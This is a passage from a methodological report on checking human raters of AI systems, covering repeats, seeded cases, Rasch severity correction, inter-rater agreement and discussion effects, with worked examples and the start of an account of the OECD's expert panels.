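To check that a rater stays consistent, researchers mix extra examples into the study set. Some repeat tasks or outputs that the rater has already scored. Others are seeded cases, which have criterion ratings but look like the other examples. Raters should know that the study includes checks, but not which examples are checks.

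### How much experts contradict themselves

Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven experienced developers to estimate how many hours they would need to make various changes to a web-based system. Each developer made 60 estimates over three half-day sessions about a month apart, estimating six of the tasks twice. On average, the higher estimate for a repeated task was 71% above the lower one. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7. Every developer had at least one repeated task where one estimate was at least double the other.

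Of the developers' 42 second estimates, 18 were higher than the first, 17 were lower and 7 were the same, so the developers did not become generally more cautious or optimistic. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of variation occasion noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The book separates occasion noise from level noise (differences in severity between people) and pattern noise (differences in how people respond to particular cases). Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that about three-quarters of a performance rating at work is noise, but that figure combines all three kinds.

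Results from other professions are similar. Collins reports in *Noise* that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy twice, their ratings had a correlation of 0.63. Dierdorff and Wilson, in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, combined studies in which people rated the tasks that make up a job, which is close to what AI experts do when they judge capability. The average correlation between a person's first and second ratings was 0.68 for specific tasks and 0.73 for more general activities. For specific tasks, the correlation was 0.73 for ratings of importance but only 0.49 for ratings of difficulty. Judging whether AI could do a task seems more like judging difficulty, so AI experts may be less consistent than the overall figures suggest, though the figure for difficulty comes from only seven estimates.

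Ashton (2000) reviewed the research on how consistently professionals judge the same case twice and concluded that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager". Average consistency differed between professions, and between studies that repeated cases in one session and those that waited days or months. In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Ashton (2012) found that experts in wine judging and six other fields agreed more closely with their own earlier judgements than with one another's. None of these fields involved rating AI, so researchers should measure their own raters' consistency instead of relying on a published figure.

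### Why inconsistency limits accuracy

If a rater's first and second scores differ only through random error, the correlation between them is the rater's reliability. A correlation of 0.64 would then mean that 64% of the variance in each set of scores is stable and 36% is random.

Random error has no relation to the right answer. Even if the stable part of the scores follows a perfect criterion exactly, the error still dilutes it:

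highest possible correlation with the criterion = √reliability = √0.64 = 0.80

If the stable part of a rater's scores correlates at only 0.9 with the criterion, the actual scores correlate with it at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). By the same formula, the ceiling is 0.79 for the pathologists, 0.82 for people rating specific tasks and 0.70 for people rating difficulty.

Averaging a rater's repeated scores raises the ceiling. If the rater with a reliability of 0.64 scored every example three times, the averaged scores would have a reliability of 0.84 and a ceiling of 0.92. Three different raters are usually a better use of the extra time, because averaging one person's scores doesn't remove that person's quirks.

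A consistent rater can still be badly wrong. Grimstad and Jørgensen chose their seven developers from an earlier experiment that had compared estimates with the time the work actually took. The most consistent developer, whose repeated estimates differed by a median of 11%, had missed the actual times by a median of 81%. Across all seven, the less consistent developers had been slightly more accurate, but leaving out that one person reversed the result. Seven people are too few to settle how consistency and accuracy are related, but this developer's results show why researchers need seeded cases as well as repeats.

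### Placing the repeats and seeded cases

Researchers can show each repeated example three times, following the advice on repeats in Baker and O'Neil's OECD chapter. Two scores can show that a rater's scoring changed, but a third helps show whether the change lasted.

Each rater should get the tasks in a different random order. If everyone rates the robot tasks last and the whole panel becomes stricter as the week goes on, the study will underrate the robots. The order can't be completely random, though, because two copies of the same task might end up next to each other. Researchers can randomise the order within each session and put the copies in different sessions.

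When a rater scores the same example twice, the gap should be long enough for them to forget the first score. Grimstad and Jørgensen left about one or two months between repeats, with at least 15 other tasks in between, and did not let the developers in their study go back to earlier answers. They assumed that the developers would not recognise the repeats. Researchers can check this assumption by asking raters at the end whether any examples seemed familiar, and can then analyse those examples separately.

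A study that lasts a week can't leave a month between two copies of the same task, but a few days and 30 or more other tasks may be enough for short task descriptions. A long wait may not matter much for detecting occasion noise. In Dierdorff and Wilson's analysis, the average correlation was 0.72 when people met the same item twice in one questionnaire and 0.69 when they repeated the questionnaire, on average 6.5 weeks later. This suggests that much of the inconsistency is present within one sitting, although the two figures come from different sets of studies and people's memory of their earlier answers may have raised the first figure. The small gap also doesn't rule out drift, because a correlation doesn't fall if a rater becomes one point stricter about everything.

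Long outputs are harder to repeat without the rater noticing. A lawyer who has spent an hour on a memo about a flooded bakery will remember it, and probably the score too. Researchers can instead make a near-copy that changes the business, names and sums of money but keeps the same legal strengths and mistakes. A small change may alter the right score, so the committee that sets criterion ratings should rate both versions. For a capability judgement, researchers could change "book a follow-up appointment for a patient" to "book a second fitting for a customer", provided the AI system has the same access to the calendar in both.

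The best examples to repeat are those the rater first scored near the middle of the scale. If a rater first gave a task 4 out of 4, the second score can't be higher, even if the rater has become more lenient. Baker and O'Neil similarly say that studies that follow AI over several years should begin with tasks that AI does badly, to leave room for improvement.

Seeded cases must come from outside the training and qualification sets. In Palermo's study of school test scoring, about one answer in 20 was seeded. That proportion works for people who score hundreds of answers, but an AI expert who rates 100 tasks would see only five seeded cases, so a small study needs a higher proportion. For example, each rater could score 100 study tasks and 20 seeded cases, and rescore five of the study tasks twice, for a total of 130 ratings over four days. Researchers should decide in advance which score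 counts for a repeated task. The first is the simplest choice, because memory of an earlier rating can't have affected it.

To limit fatigue, researchers need some control over when raters work. The rating system can release one day's examples at a time, which would have stopped the A-level raters who rushed through everything in one sitting. It can also record how long each rating takes. To see whether accuracy falls during a session, researchers can put some seeded cases near the start and others near the end, and swap the two groups of cases for half the raters, as with practice sets.

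| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats within one session | Occasion noise | Steady mistakes, and noise that memory hides |
| Repeats across sessions | Occasion noise and drift | Steady mistakes |
| Near-copies | The same, where raters would recognise an exact repeat | The same, and a changed detail may justify a new score |
| Seeded cases across sessions | Mistakes, severity and drift away from the criterion | Errors that the rater shares with the criterion |
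| Seeded cases early and late in a session | Fatigue | A decline that begins between sessions |

Repeats need no criterion rating. As Collins points out, researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right.

### A worked example

Suppose a rater scores four tasks three times each on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Task | First score | Second score | Third score |
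|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

Each task gives three pairs of scores to compare: first with second, first with third, and second with third. All three pairs match for tasks 1 and 4, and one of the three pairs matches for each of tasks 2 and 3. That is 8 matches out of 12, or 67%.

The within-rater standard deviation measures how much a rater's repeated scores for the same task vary. The variance is 0 for tasks 1 and 4 and 1/3 for tasks 2 and 3. The average is 1/6, and its square root is 0.41 points. Hopkins, in *Measures of Reliability in Sports Medicine and Science*, calls this the typical error and treats it separately from any shift in the average and from the correlation between repeated measurements.

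An agreement rate of 67% is not alarming. A rater who matches the criterion score 85% of the time, and otherwise misses by one point in a random direction, would give the same item the same score twice only about 73% of the time.

Suppose another rater's scores are (4,4,3), (3,3,2), (2,2,2) and (1,1,1). The agreement is again 67% and the standard deviation is again 0.41, but both changes are downward and come in the third round. The average falls from 2.5 in the first two rounds to 2.0 in the third, which looks more like drift. Researchers should therefore compare the averages for each round as well as count matches.

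Four repeated tasks are too few to be sure that a rater has drifted. With a typical error of 0.41, the standard error of the change in the average is 0.29 points, so a half-point fall could easily be luck. With 20 repeated tasks, the standard error would be 0.13, and the same fall would be strong evidence of drift. In the 130-rating study, comparing the first ten seeded cases with the last ten is a better test for drift than the five repeated tasks. The standard error of that comparison is about 0.17 points for a rater who is right 85% of the time.

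### Separating drift from progress in AI

In a capability study, a rater's scores may rise between March and September because the rater has become more lenient or because AI has improved. If the rater is asked about "current AI" both times, researchers can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

A fixed reference date separates the two. In September, the rater scores the repeated tasks once for the systems available in March and once for the systems available in September. The results might be:

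| Session | Systems rated | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| March | March | 2.4 |
| September | March | 2.7 |
| September | September | 3.3 |

The rater's average score for current systems has risen by 0.9 points. The rater also now scores the March systems 0.3 points higher, although those systems have not changed. Subtracting that 0.3 leaves 0.6 points as the rater's estimate of progress in AI.

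The 0.3 may not be an error. *Daniel Kahneman on Noise* (Social Science Space, 2021) reports that Kahneman calls a fingerprint analyst noisy if, from the print alone, the analyst finds a match one day and an inconclusive result on another, but treats a change of mind caused by extra information separately. Grimstad and Jørgensen likewise exclude changes that come from learning. An AI expert may discover in June that a system from March could already run a program's tests, and would then be right to raise that system's score. Asking raters for a one-line reason whenever they score an old system can help distinguish such discoveries from drift.

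Hindsight is harder to remove, but having raters reread the dated briefing on the March systems should help. If those systems are still available, researchers can also run them on a few of the tasks. Keeping the study short enough to avoid the problem is easier, but that isn't possible when a study tracks AI over years.

Output grading makes consistency easier to check because raters can grade the same work again. If a lawyer gives the same memo a 4 in March and a 3 in September, the memo hasn't changed, but the lawyer's standards may have risen after months of reading better ones. A study that compares old and new AI systems should therefore mix their outputs in every session. Otherwise, the older systems' grades will partly reflect earlier standards.

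### Estimating severity and correcting for it

If a rater is consistently too severe, researchers can correct the scores. Suppose raters D and E score the same ten memos, and D's average is 3.0 while E's is 2.5. D then gives one AI system's memos an average of 3.2, and E gives another system's memos 2.9. Because E is half a point stricter than D, the second system would get 3.4 on D's scale. That would put it 0.2 points ahead of the first system, although it is 0.3 points behind in the uncorrected scores.

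With many raters and only partial overlap between them, researchers can use a statistical model that estimates everyone's severity at once. A common choice is the many-facet Rasch model. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, it assumes that

log(chance of the higher score / chance of the lower score) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Each output has a quality, each aspect being scored has a difficulty (full marks for accuracy may be harder to get than full marks for clarity), and each rater has a severity. The threshold measures how hard it is to move from the lower score to the higher one. If an average rater is equally likely to give a memo a 3 or a 4, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 4 only 27% of the time when choosing between those two scores.

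The model requires overlap in the cases that raters score. If some raters score only legal memos and the others score only medical ones, low legal scores could result from bad memos or severe raters, and no calculation could separate the two causes. Seeded cases that every rater scores can provide this overlap, as long as every rater is qualified to judge them.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a method that copied each article's first three sentences.

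The language model T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models, followed by a model trained on summaries from the same news outlets and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had scored too high because their raters were lenient, and others too low because their raters were severe.

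Differences in rater severity may not fully explain the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. One of the human-feedback models had already moved from third place to second in a simpler analysis that did not adjust for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one, and separate models don't automatically share a zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept. Researchers who correct for severity this way should also report the raw ranking and be wary of any conclusion that only one ranking supports.

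The analysis is more convincing as a way to find raters who need a closer look. Rater 10 was severe and also kept to the middle of the scale, a habit known as centrality. The model detects centrality through a rater's thresholds. If they are far apart, the rater gives the top and bottom scores only to extremely good and extremely bad outputs.

Rater 10 may have been right, though. Most of the other raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that the summaries may have deserved them, or that the raters may have been unable to tell the levels apart. In the second case, Rater 10 could have been one of the few who noticed the faults. The model measures severity relative to the rest of the panel, so a lenient panel makes an accurate rater look harsh. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the quality of the seeded cases at their criterion ratings,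 so that the model measures everyone's severity against those ratings.

Correcting for a rater's severity cannot fix erratic scores. The Rasch model has two measures of how well a rater's scores fit its predictions, infit and outfit. Outfit is especially sensitive to the occasional very surprising score. Both should be close to 1. A higher value means the scores are more erratic than the model predicts, and a very low value can be a sign of centrality. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, use 0.7 and 1.3 as limits. They note that other researchers accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5, or recommend 0.8 to 1.2 for high-stakes decisions.

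A single correction also fails if a rater's severity depends on the material. In the OpenAI data, raters' estimated severity varied with the source of the summaries, although some estimates came from few ratings. An AI expert might similarly be strict about robots and generous about chatbots, so subtracting the same amount from both sets of scores would leave both wrong.

### When to warn, retrain, rescore or remove a rater

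Researchers should write their rules for judging a rater's consistency before the study begins. Otherwise, they may be quicker to find fault with a rater whose scores spoil an interesting result.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe one option, which is to flag raters below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on each measure. This suits a panel of hundreds. With 15 raters, it would always flag the most severe and most lenient raters, even if both were excellent, and it would miss a problem that most of the panel shared, so a small study needs limits based on the criterion.

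The rules below are illustrative and assume the 130-rating study, with its 20 seeded cases for each rater:

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| A miss of two or more points on a seeded case, or a repeat that moves by two or more | Warn the rater, who rereads the rubric before continuing |
| Six or fewer exact matches on the first ten seeded cases | Pause the rater's work, retrain, and give a new qualification set |
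| Scores that are consistently more than a quarter of a point too high or too low, with good agreement on repeats | Let the rater continue, and correct the scores afterwards |
| A pass on the new qualification set | Let the rater return, and rescore the work done since the last satisfactory check |
| A failure on the new qualification set | Remove the rater, and have other qualified raters rescore that work |

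A rater who is still right 85% of the time has a 5% chance of scoring six or fewer out of ten on the first test. In a panel of 12 such raters, there is a 46% chance that at least one will score that low, so a bad result should lead to a second test with new items, not immediate removal. If the second test requires 16 out of 20, the chance that a given rater who is still 85% accurate fails both is below 1%. A rater whose accuracy has fallen to 60% has a 62% chance of failing the first test and, if retraining doesn't help, only a 5% chance of passing the second.

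Before acting on one rater's results, researchers should compare them with the rest of the panel's. If only one rater misses a seeded case, the rater is probably at fault, but if most of the panel errs in the same direction, researchers should recheck the criterion. If the whole panel becomes more generous in the same week, the cause may be news of an impressive new AI system, and reminding the panel of the reference date makes more sense than retraining all 12 raters.

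Warnings should not give away the answers to seeded cases that other raters have not yet seen. The trainer can use an old training example that raises the same point, or discuss the seeded case and then stop using it. The rater is not allowed to change earlier scores.

Rescoring should cover everything the rater has scored since last passing a check, and whoever rescores the work should not see the old scores. If researchers rescore only the ratings that look too low, they will push the average up even when the rater was accurate. They should keep the original scores and report the study's main result with and without them.

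## Why agreement between raters counts for less

Baker and O'Neil's chapter for the OECD ranks criterion agreement and intra-rater consistency ahead of inter-rater agreement. The best argument for this ranking is that raters can agree with one another and all be wrong, whereas raters who closely match the criterion ratings usually agree with one another too, because they are all close to the same ratings.

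### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two raters each score 100 tasks and each match a correct criterion on 90 of them. Each has missed ten tasks, so at least one of them has missed at most 20. On the other 80 or more, both gave the criterion score, so they also matched each other. If two raters match the criterion at rates a and b, then

agreement between them ≥ a + b − 1

On yes/no questions, two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently agree 82% of the time. Real raters often agree more than this, because they can make the same mistakes.

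Two raters can agree on every example and still be wrong on every one, as raters B and C were in their first round. Two raters' agreement rate does limit how accurate they can be, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If they agree at a rate of g, their average accuracy is at most (1 + g)/2. The professionals who graded OpenAI's GDPval tasks agreed 71% of the time, so if every comparison had a right answer, their average accuracy was at most about 86% and could have been much lower.

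High agreement between raters is only weak evidence that their ratings are accurate, although low agreement is evidence of error. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, calls it paradoxical that high agreement can occur with low accuracy. Comparing raters with one another can't show that the whole panel is too generous.

Measuring agreement can also make a useful rater look useless. A rater who is always one point too severe has 0% exact agreement with an accurate colleague, and that figure doesn't show which of them is wrong. Comparing their scores with the criterion does, and researchers can then add a point to the severe rater's scores. This correction is less reliable at the bottom of the scale, because a severe rater who can't go below 1 gives a 1 both to tasks that deserve a 1 and to tasks that deserve a 2, and adding a point won't separate them.

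### Why consistency needs its own check

Researchers measure raters' agreement with the criterion on the qualification set and the seeded cases, which may be easier or clearer than the study tasks. Repeated cases need no criterion rating, so researchers can use them to measure consistency on the study tasks themselves.

Interpreting disagreement between raters also requires knowing how consistent each rater is. If two raters each have a reliability of 0.64 and their random errors are independent, their scores can't correlate at more than 0.64, even if their underlying opinions are identical. An observed correlation of 0.48 would then mean that their stable opinions correlate at 0.75 (0.48/0.64). If both had a reliability of 0.96, it would mean a correlation of only 0.50 between their stable opinions.

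These two pairs need different help, but researchers can't tell them apart by inter-rater agreement alone, because it is the same for both. The first pair may need clearer wording or fewer tasks a day. Each rater in the second pair consistently applies a different standard, so the researchers should find out what the two standards are and which one fits the rubric.

### What averaging can repair

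Averaging several raters' scores reduces the errors that they make separately, but leaves the errors that they all make. Suppose every AI expert on a panel has read the same announcements, and that this pushes all their scores for a given task up or down together. These shared errors vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Each expert also makes individual errors with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the errors are independent, the error variance of the average of k raters is

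0.5² + 1.0²/k = 0.25 + 1/k

| Raters | Error variance | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 points |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 points |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 points |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.59 points |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.51 points |

Going from one rater to four removes 60% of the error variance. Going from 10 to 100 makes very little difference, and no number of raters can bring the variance below 0.25.

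Shared error also raises agreement. Suppose the tasks' true scores have a variance of 1. With the errors above, two raters' scores correlate with each other at 0.56, and each rater's scores correlate with the true scores at 0.67. If the standard deviation of the shared error doubles to 1.0, the correlation between raters rises to 0.67, but each rater's correlation with the true scores falls to 0.58. A researcher who measured only inter-rater agreement would wrongly conclude that the panel had improved.

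Experts in some fields give very similar answers. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between sports forecasters, 0.82 to 0.96 between economic modellers and 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts, and suggests that consulting many of them is often not worthwhile. Forecasters who are all good will also give similar forecasts, so high correlations are not necessarily a bad sign. Researchers need an outside check to tell shared knowledge from shared error.

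Once a study has four or five raters for each task, researchers may do better to spend the next rater's fee on running a real system on a random sample of tasks. If the panel is 0.4 points too generous on average, they can subtract 0.4 from its ratings. Subtraction can't correct the part of the shared error that varies from task to task, but researchers can use the sample to estimate how large that part is. For output grading, where there is no such test, they could recruit the next rater from a different background, because that person is less likely to share the panel's mistakes.

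### When the procedure creates the agreement

In many assessments, two judges score each piece of work, and a third scores it if the first two differ by more than one point. The third score replaces whichever of the first two is further from it. Judges whose scores often differ from their colleagues' may have to retrain or may lose the job, so judges have a reason to give the score they expect a colleague to give.

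Linacre (2002), in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, invented a set of scores in which no two judges differed by more than a point on the same piece of work, and analysed it with a Rasch model. The rating scale spanned about 40 of the model's units, where a gap of three units corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. Real assessments that use the third-judge rule sometimes report ranges of more than 30 units. The rule makes the judges look extremely precise by removing evidence of their disagreements. Linacre concludes that forcing judges to agree makes them less independent and the results less valid.

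A rule of this kind can produce respectable agreement from no information at all. Suppose two people pick scores from 1 to 5 at random, without reading the tasks. Whenever their scores are too far apart, the researchers have both of them score the task again. Over a large number of tasks, the results would be:

| Rule | Scores within one point | Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) |
|---|---|---|
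| No rescoring | 52% | 0 |
| Rescore until the gap is two points or less | 68% | 0.50 |
| Rescore until the gap is one point or less | 100% | 0.82 |

The agreement figures in Shao and colleagues' 2025 study are hard to interpret because additional reviews kept the standard deviation of each task's ratings to 1 or less. Alpha was 0.539 for how far current AI could automate a task and 0.511 for how much human involvement the task would need. With two ratings, this limit allows a gap of two points under one common formula for the standard deviation, but only one point under the other.

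Shao and colleagues don't say which formula they used for alpha, or whether they calculated it before or after the additional reviews. If they calculated it before, 0.539 is a fair measure of how much the experts agreed independently. If they calculated it afterwards and allowed two-point gaps, the rule alone could account for most of that figure.

None of this suggests that the experts were guessing. They were doctoral students, researchers and engineers who worked on language models and AI agents at institutions including Stanford, MIT, Google and xAI, and the reviews may well have caught careless errors. But people who do similar work and read the same papers may also share the same mistakes, and the reviews would miss those mistakes because they cover only ratings that differ. Testing real agents on a few dozen of the 844 tasks would be a better check on the ratings than a higher alpha.

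Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by calculating agreement from the first, independent scores and reporting how many of them later changed. They can also check whether agreement is suspiciously high. Winsteps' *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, from the manual for a program that fits the many-facet Rasch model, explains that raters who match more often than the model expects are probably not independent, which makes the reported standard errors too small. In the manual's example, raters matched 17,838 times when the model expected about 13,063. The manual suggests multiplying the standard errors by 1.17, the square root of the ratio of observed to expected matches.

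### When discussion corrects mistakes

Discussion can produce agreement in the same way, and Baker and O'Neil rule it out among study raters to avoid a "socially defined rating".

Whether discussion does harm depends on why people change their minds. In the averaging example, the average of the four raters' independent scores has an error variance of 0.50. If they all defer to the most confident rater, who is no more accurate than the others, the variance rises to 1.25, the same as for a single rater. If they agree on the average of their scores, it stays at 0.50. If one of them looks up the AI system's documentation and finds that all four were wrong about its tools, and correcting this removes all of their shared error, the variance falls to 0.25. In each case they end with four identical scores, so their final agreement is 100% whether or not the discussion helped.

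The evidence on discussion is mixed. In the eye study described earlier, retinal specialists who discussed their disagreements found cases of disease that their majority vote had missed. Johnson, Penny and colleagues reported in 2005 that scores agreed through discussion correlated more closely with experts' scores than averaged scores did. But Clauser, Clyman and Swanson found in 1999 that discussion made scores only slightly more precise, and Smolik concluded in 2008 that it was an unsatisfactory way to resolve differences between scores, though useful for training.

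Discussion seems most likely to help when raters can check the point in dispute. A specialist can point out a tiny haemorrhage on a photograph, and a lawyer can show that a memo misquotes a ruling. Discussion is riskier when raters disagree about how much a fault matters, because they have nothing to look up and the most senior or stubborn rater may win the argument.

Whether raters should discuss their scores also depends on what the scores are for. A committee that sets criterion ratings needs a single, well-reasoned answer, so it can reasonably argue at length. Study raters should work independently, because researchers need their separate opinions to see how uncertain the result is.

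Researchers who want raters to share what they know, as the OECD later did, could use the Delphi technique, which Rowe and Wright (2001) describe in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Panellists stay anonymous and give estimates over several rounds. The organisers control what information passes between them, and the average of the last round becomes the group's judgement. In a capability study, each expert might rate a task and write a one-line reason, read the others' reasons without names, and then rate the task again. Because the reasons are anonymous, an expert who writes "this agent can't log in to the booking system" may change several minds without having to contradict a famous professor in public.

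This still breaks Baker and O'Neil's rule, because the second scores are no longer independent. Researchers can test whether the exchange is worth that loss by including seeded cases in both rounds. Suppose exact agreement between raters rises from 60% to 85%. If their criterion agreement rises from 70% to 82%, they have learned something from one another. If it rises only to 71%, they have mostly learned to give the same answer, and the study should use the first scores.

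### The case for giving agreement more weight

In 1974, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued that agreement among experts in the same field is a necessary condition of expertise. When tasks have right answers, the inequality above supports his argument. If two AI experts agree on only half of a set of tasks, they can't both be right 90% of the time.

David Weiss and James Shanteau replied that people can agree on poor answers. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed an alternative that needs neither a criterion nor a second rater. They argue that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their index, called CWS, is a ratio:

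CWS = variation between different examples / variation between repeats of the same example

The index is usually calculated from the mean squares in an analysis of variance. For the three invented raters in the first table, who each scored five examples twice, this gives Rater A an index of 29 (2.9/0.1) and Rater C an index of 5.4 (3.25/0.6). C's lower index reflects erratic scoring, which the perfect agreement between B and C in the first round had hidden. But Rater B's index is infinite because B repeated every score exactly, even though none of those scores was correct. Weiss and Shanteau recognise that a judge can do well on the index by responding consistently to something irrelevant. For example, a grader who scored legal memos by their length would get a very high index.

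When people are good at a task, closeness to the group can be a better guide to their accuracy than the CWS index. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from several distances. Ranking them by CWS, calculated from how far they hit the ball, gave a rank correlation of 0.68 with their real accuracy. Ranking them by how close their distances were to the group's average gave 0.89. Golfers can see the target and tend to miss it in different directions, so their average is probably near it. Closeness to the group is a worse guide for AI experts judging a task that nobody has tried, because a mistaken belief about the technology can bias them all in the same direction.

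Agreement can also provide an estimate of accuracy, if researchers are willing to assume that raters make their mistakes independently. For yes/no questions and two equally accurate raters, agreement is g = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the accuracy of each. If both are right more than half the time, this gives

p = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

If two raters choose between two answers, are equally accurate and better than chance, and make errors independently, agreement of 82% implies that each is right 90% of the time. Paul Lehner of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, starts with this kind of estimate in his method for testing automated systems that may be more accurate than their human raters. The method uses the ratings to calculate each answer's probability, then checks how often the system gives the most probable one. In simulations, it produced reasonable estimates of the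 system's accuracy.

But the formula depends on the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. The two experts in the kappa example, who each said yes to a random 90% of tasks, also agreed 82% of the time, so the formula would put their accuracy at 90%. If AI can really do half the tasks, they are right only 50% of the time.

Inter-rater agreement is probably most useful as an early warning of a vague rubric. Researchers can calculate it on the first afternoon, without criterion ratings or repeated tasks. If 12 experts give similar scores to every chatbot task but anything from 1 to 4 to every robot task, the rubric may not say whether the robot can work in a specially prepared room. Researchers can then read the experts' written reasons for the robot scores, which should show whether the wording is at fault.

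### When experts disagree about what is good

The ranking is hardest to apply when no criterion is defensible. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists grade 360 answers from four language models to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, potential harm and clarity about the limits of AI. Before grading, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

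The three raters still agreed very little. The pooled ICC for a single rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers. For the average of all three, it was 0.525. On individual factors, the single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Disagreement was greatest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of about 0.6 points. It was smallest for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, with an average deviation of 0.46 points.

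Much of the disagreement went in one direction. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The largest gap was on the factor covering boundaries and disclaimers, where A averaged 3.8 and C averaged 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, C explained that a high score required the system to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. More generally, A's first concern was whether anything in the answer could hurt someone, B's was whether the user would go on to seek help, and C's was whether the answer suited the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, and that more calibration or adjudication would only make a rater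 abandon theirs.

The psychiatrists probably do hold different values, but a better rubric could still have removed some of the disagreement. Raters could record whether the answer says explicitly that it comes from an AI, and separately whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably agree on both points. They would still disagree about whether an explicit reminder is necessary, but the researchers would now make that value judgement when they combined the two ratings into a safety score, and they would at least have to state it openly.

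The study also can't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from clinical philosophy. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study has no measure of intra-rater consistency, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. A pattern as regular as 163 out of 170 can't be random, but some of the smaller differences might be. Having each psychiatrist rescore 30 of the answers would have helped, although not much on boundaries, because a rater who gives 92% of answers a 2 will repeat at least 85% of their scores even if the exceptions are random. This is why Weiss and Shanteau's index also requires different scores for different cases.

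The harm scores are also ambiguous, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on all eight factors but later treat high scores on the two harm factors as meaning more harm. C's averages on those factors were 4.73 and 4.78. These could mean that C thought nearly all the answers were dangerous, which fits C's strictness elsewhere. But they could also mean that C thought nearly all of them were harmless, which would undermine the claim that C applied a single demanding standard.

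Despite these problems, the study is good evidence against treating an average as the correct score. If A scores an answer 4 for its boundaries and C scores it 2, the average is 3, which neither rater thinks it deserves. Correcting for severity wouldn't help much, because C's scores on this factor hardly distinguish one answer from another.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin and keeping their ratings separate by approach. They also suggest measuring reliability on each factor before deciding whether to average, though none of their eight factors reached the usual minimum of 0.40 for a single rater. It also makes sense to measure agreement separately for each AI system, because a figure from one may not apply to another. On boundaries, for example, the psychiatrists disagreed more about GPT-5's answers than about any other model's.

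In a study like this, inter-rater agreement deserves more weight than Baker and O'Neil's ranking gives it, because low agreement is one of the main findings. Raters should still be consistent, and researchers can use criterion ratings for the parts that have a right answer, such as whether an emergency phone number is correct. For the rest, they can report how many answers meet each expert's standard. A hospital choosing a chatbot could then see that most of a system's answers meet expert A's standard and almost none meet expert C's, and decide which standard suits its patients.

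## What happened when the OECD asked experts to rate AI

The psychiatrists disagreed about what makes a good answer. The AI experts who worked for the OECD between 2016 and 2022 had a more basic problem, because they were often imagining different systems when they gave their ratings. The OECD published a good deal about how its panels worked, so the panels are a useful test of the procedures described so far.

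| Date | Experts | What they rated | Scale | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 11 | Adult literacy, numeracy and computer problem-solving questions | Yes, Maybe, No | During a two-day meeting |
| December 2021 | 11 | 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions | 0% to 100% in steps of 25, or "Don't know" | Online, after rating |
| September 2022 | 4 specialists in mathematical reasoning | The 56 numeracy questions | The same | Online, after rating |
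| 2022 | 12 from the core group | 20 school science questions | The same | Online, after rating |
| 2022 | 33 new experts | The same 20 questions | Any figure from 0% to 100% | None |
| July 2022 | 12 | 13 occupational tasks | 0% to 100% in steps of 25, or "Don't know" | Online, after rating |

### Literacy and numeracy

The literacy and numeracy questions came from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, an international test for people aged 16 to 65. No AI system had been built for this test, so the experts had to imagine a team spending up to a year and $1 million adapting existing techniques to it. In 2016, some experts used "Maybe" to mean they didn't know, and others used it to mean a hesitant yes, so the OECD switched to percentages in 2021.

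Six of the 2016 experts returned for the 2021 panel, and five new ones joined. They had two weeks to rate 113 questions online. Before the group discussion, each expert received a sheet showing his or her ratings beside the group's averages. Afterwards they could change their ratings, but none did, according to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*.

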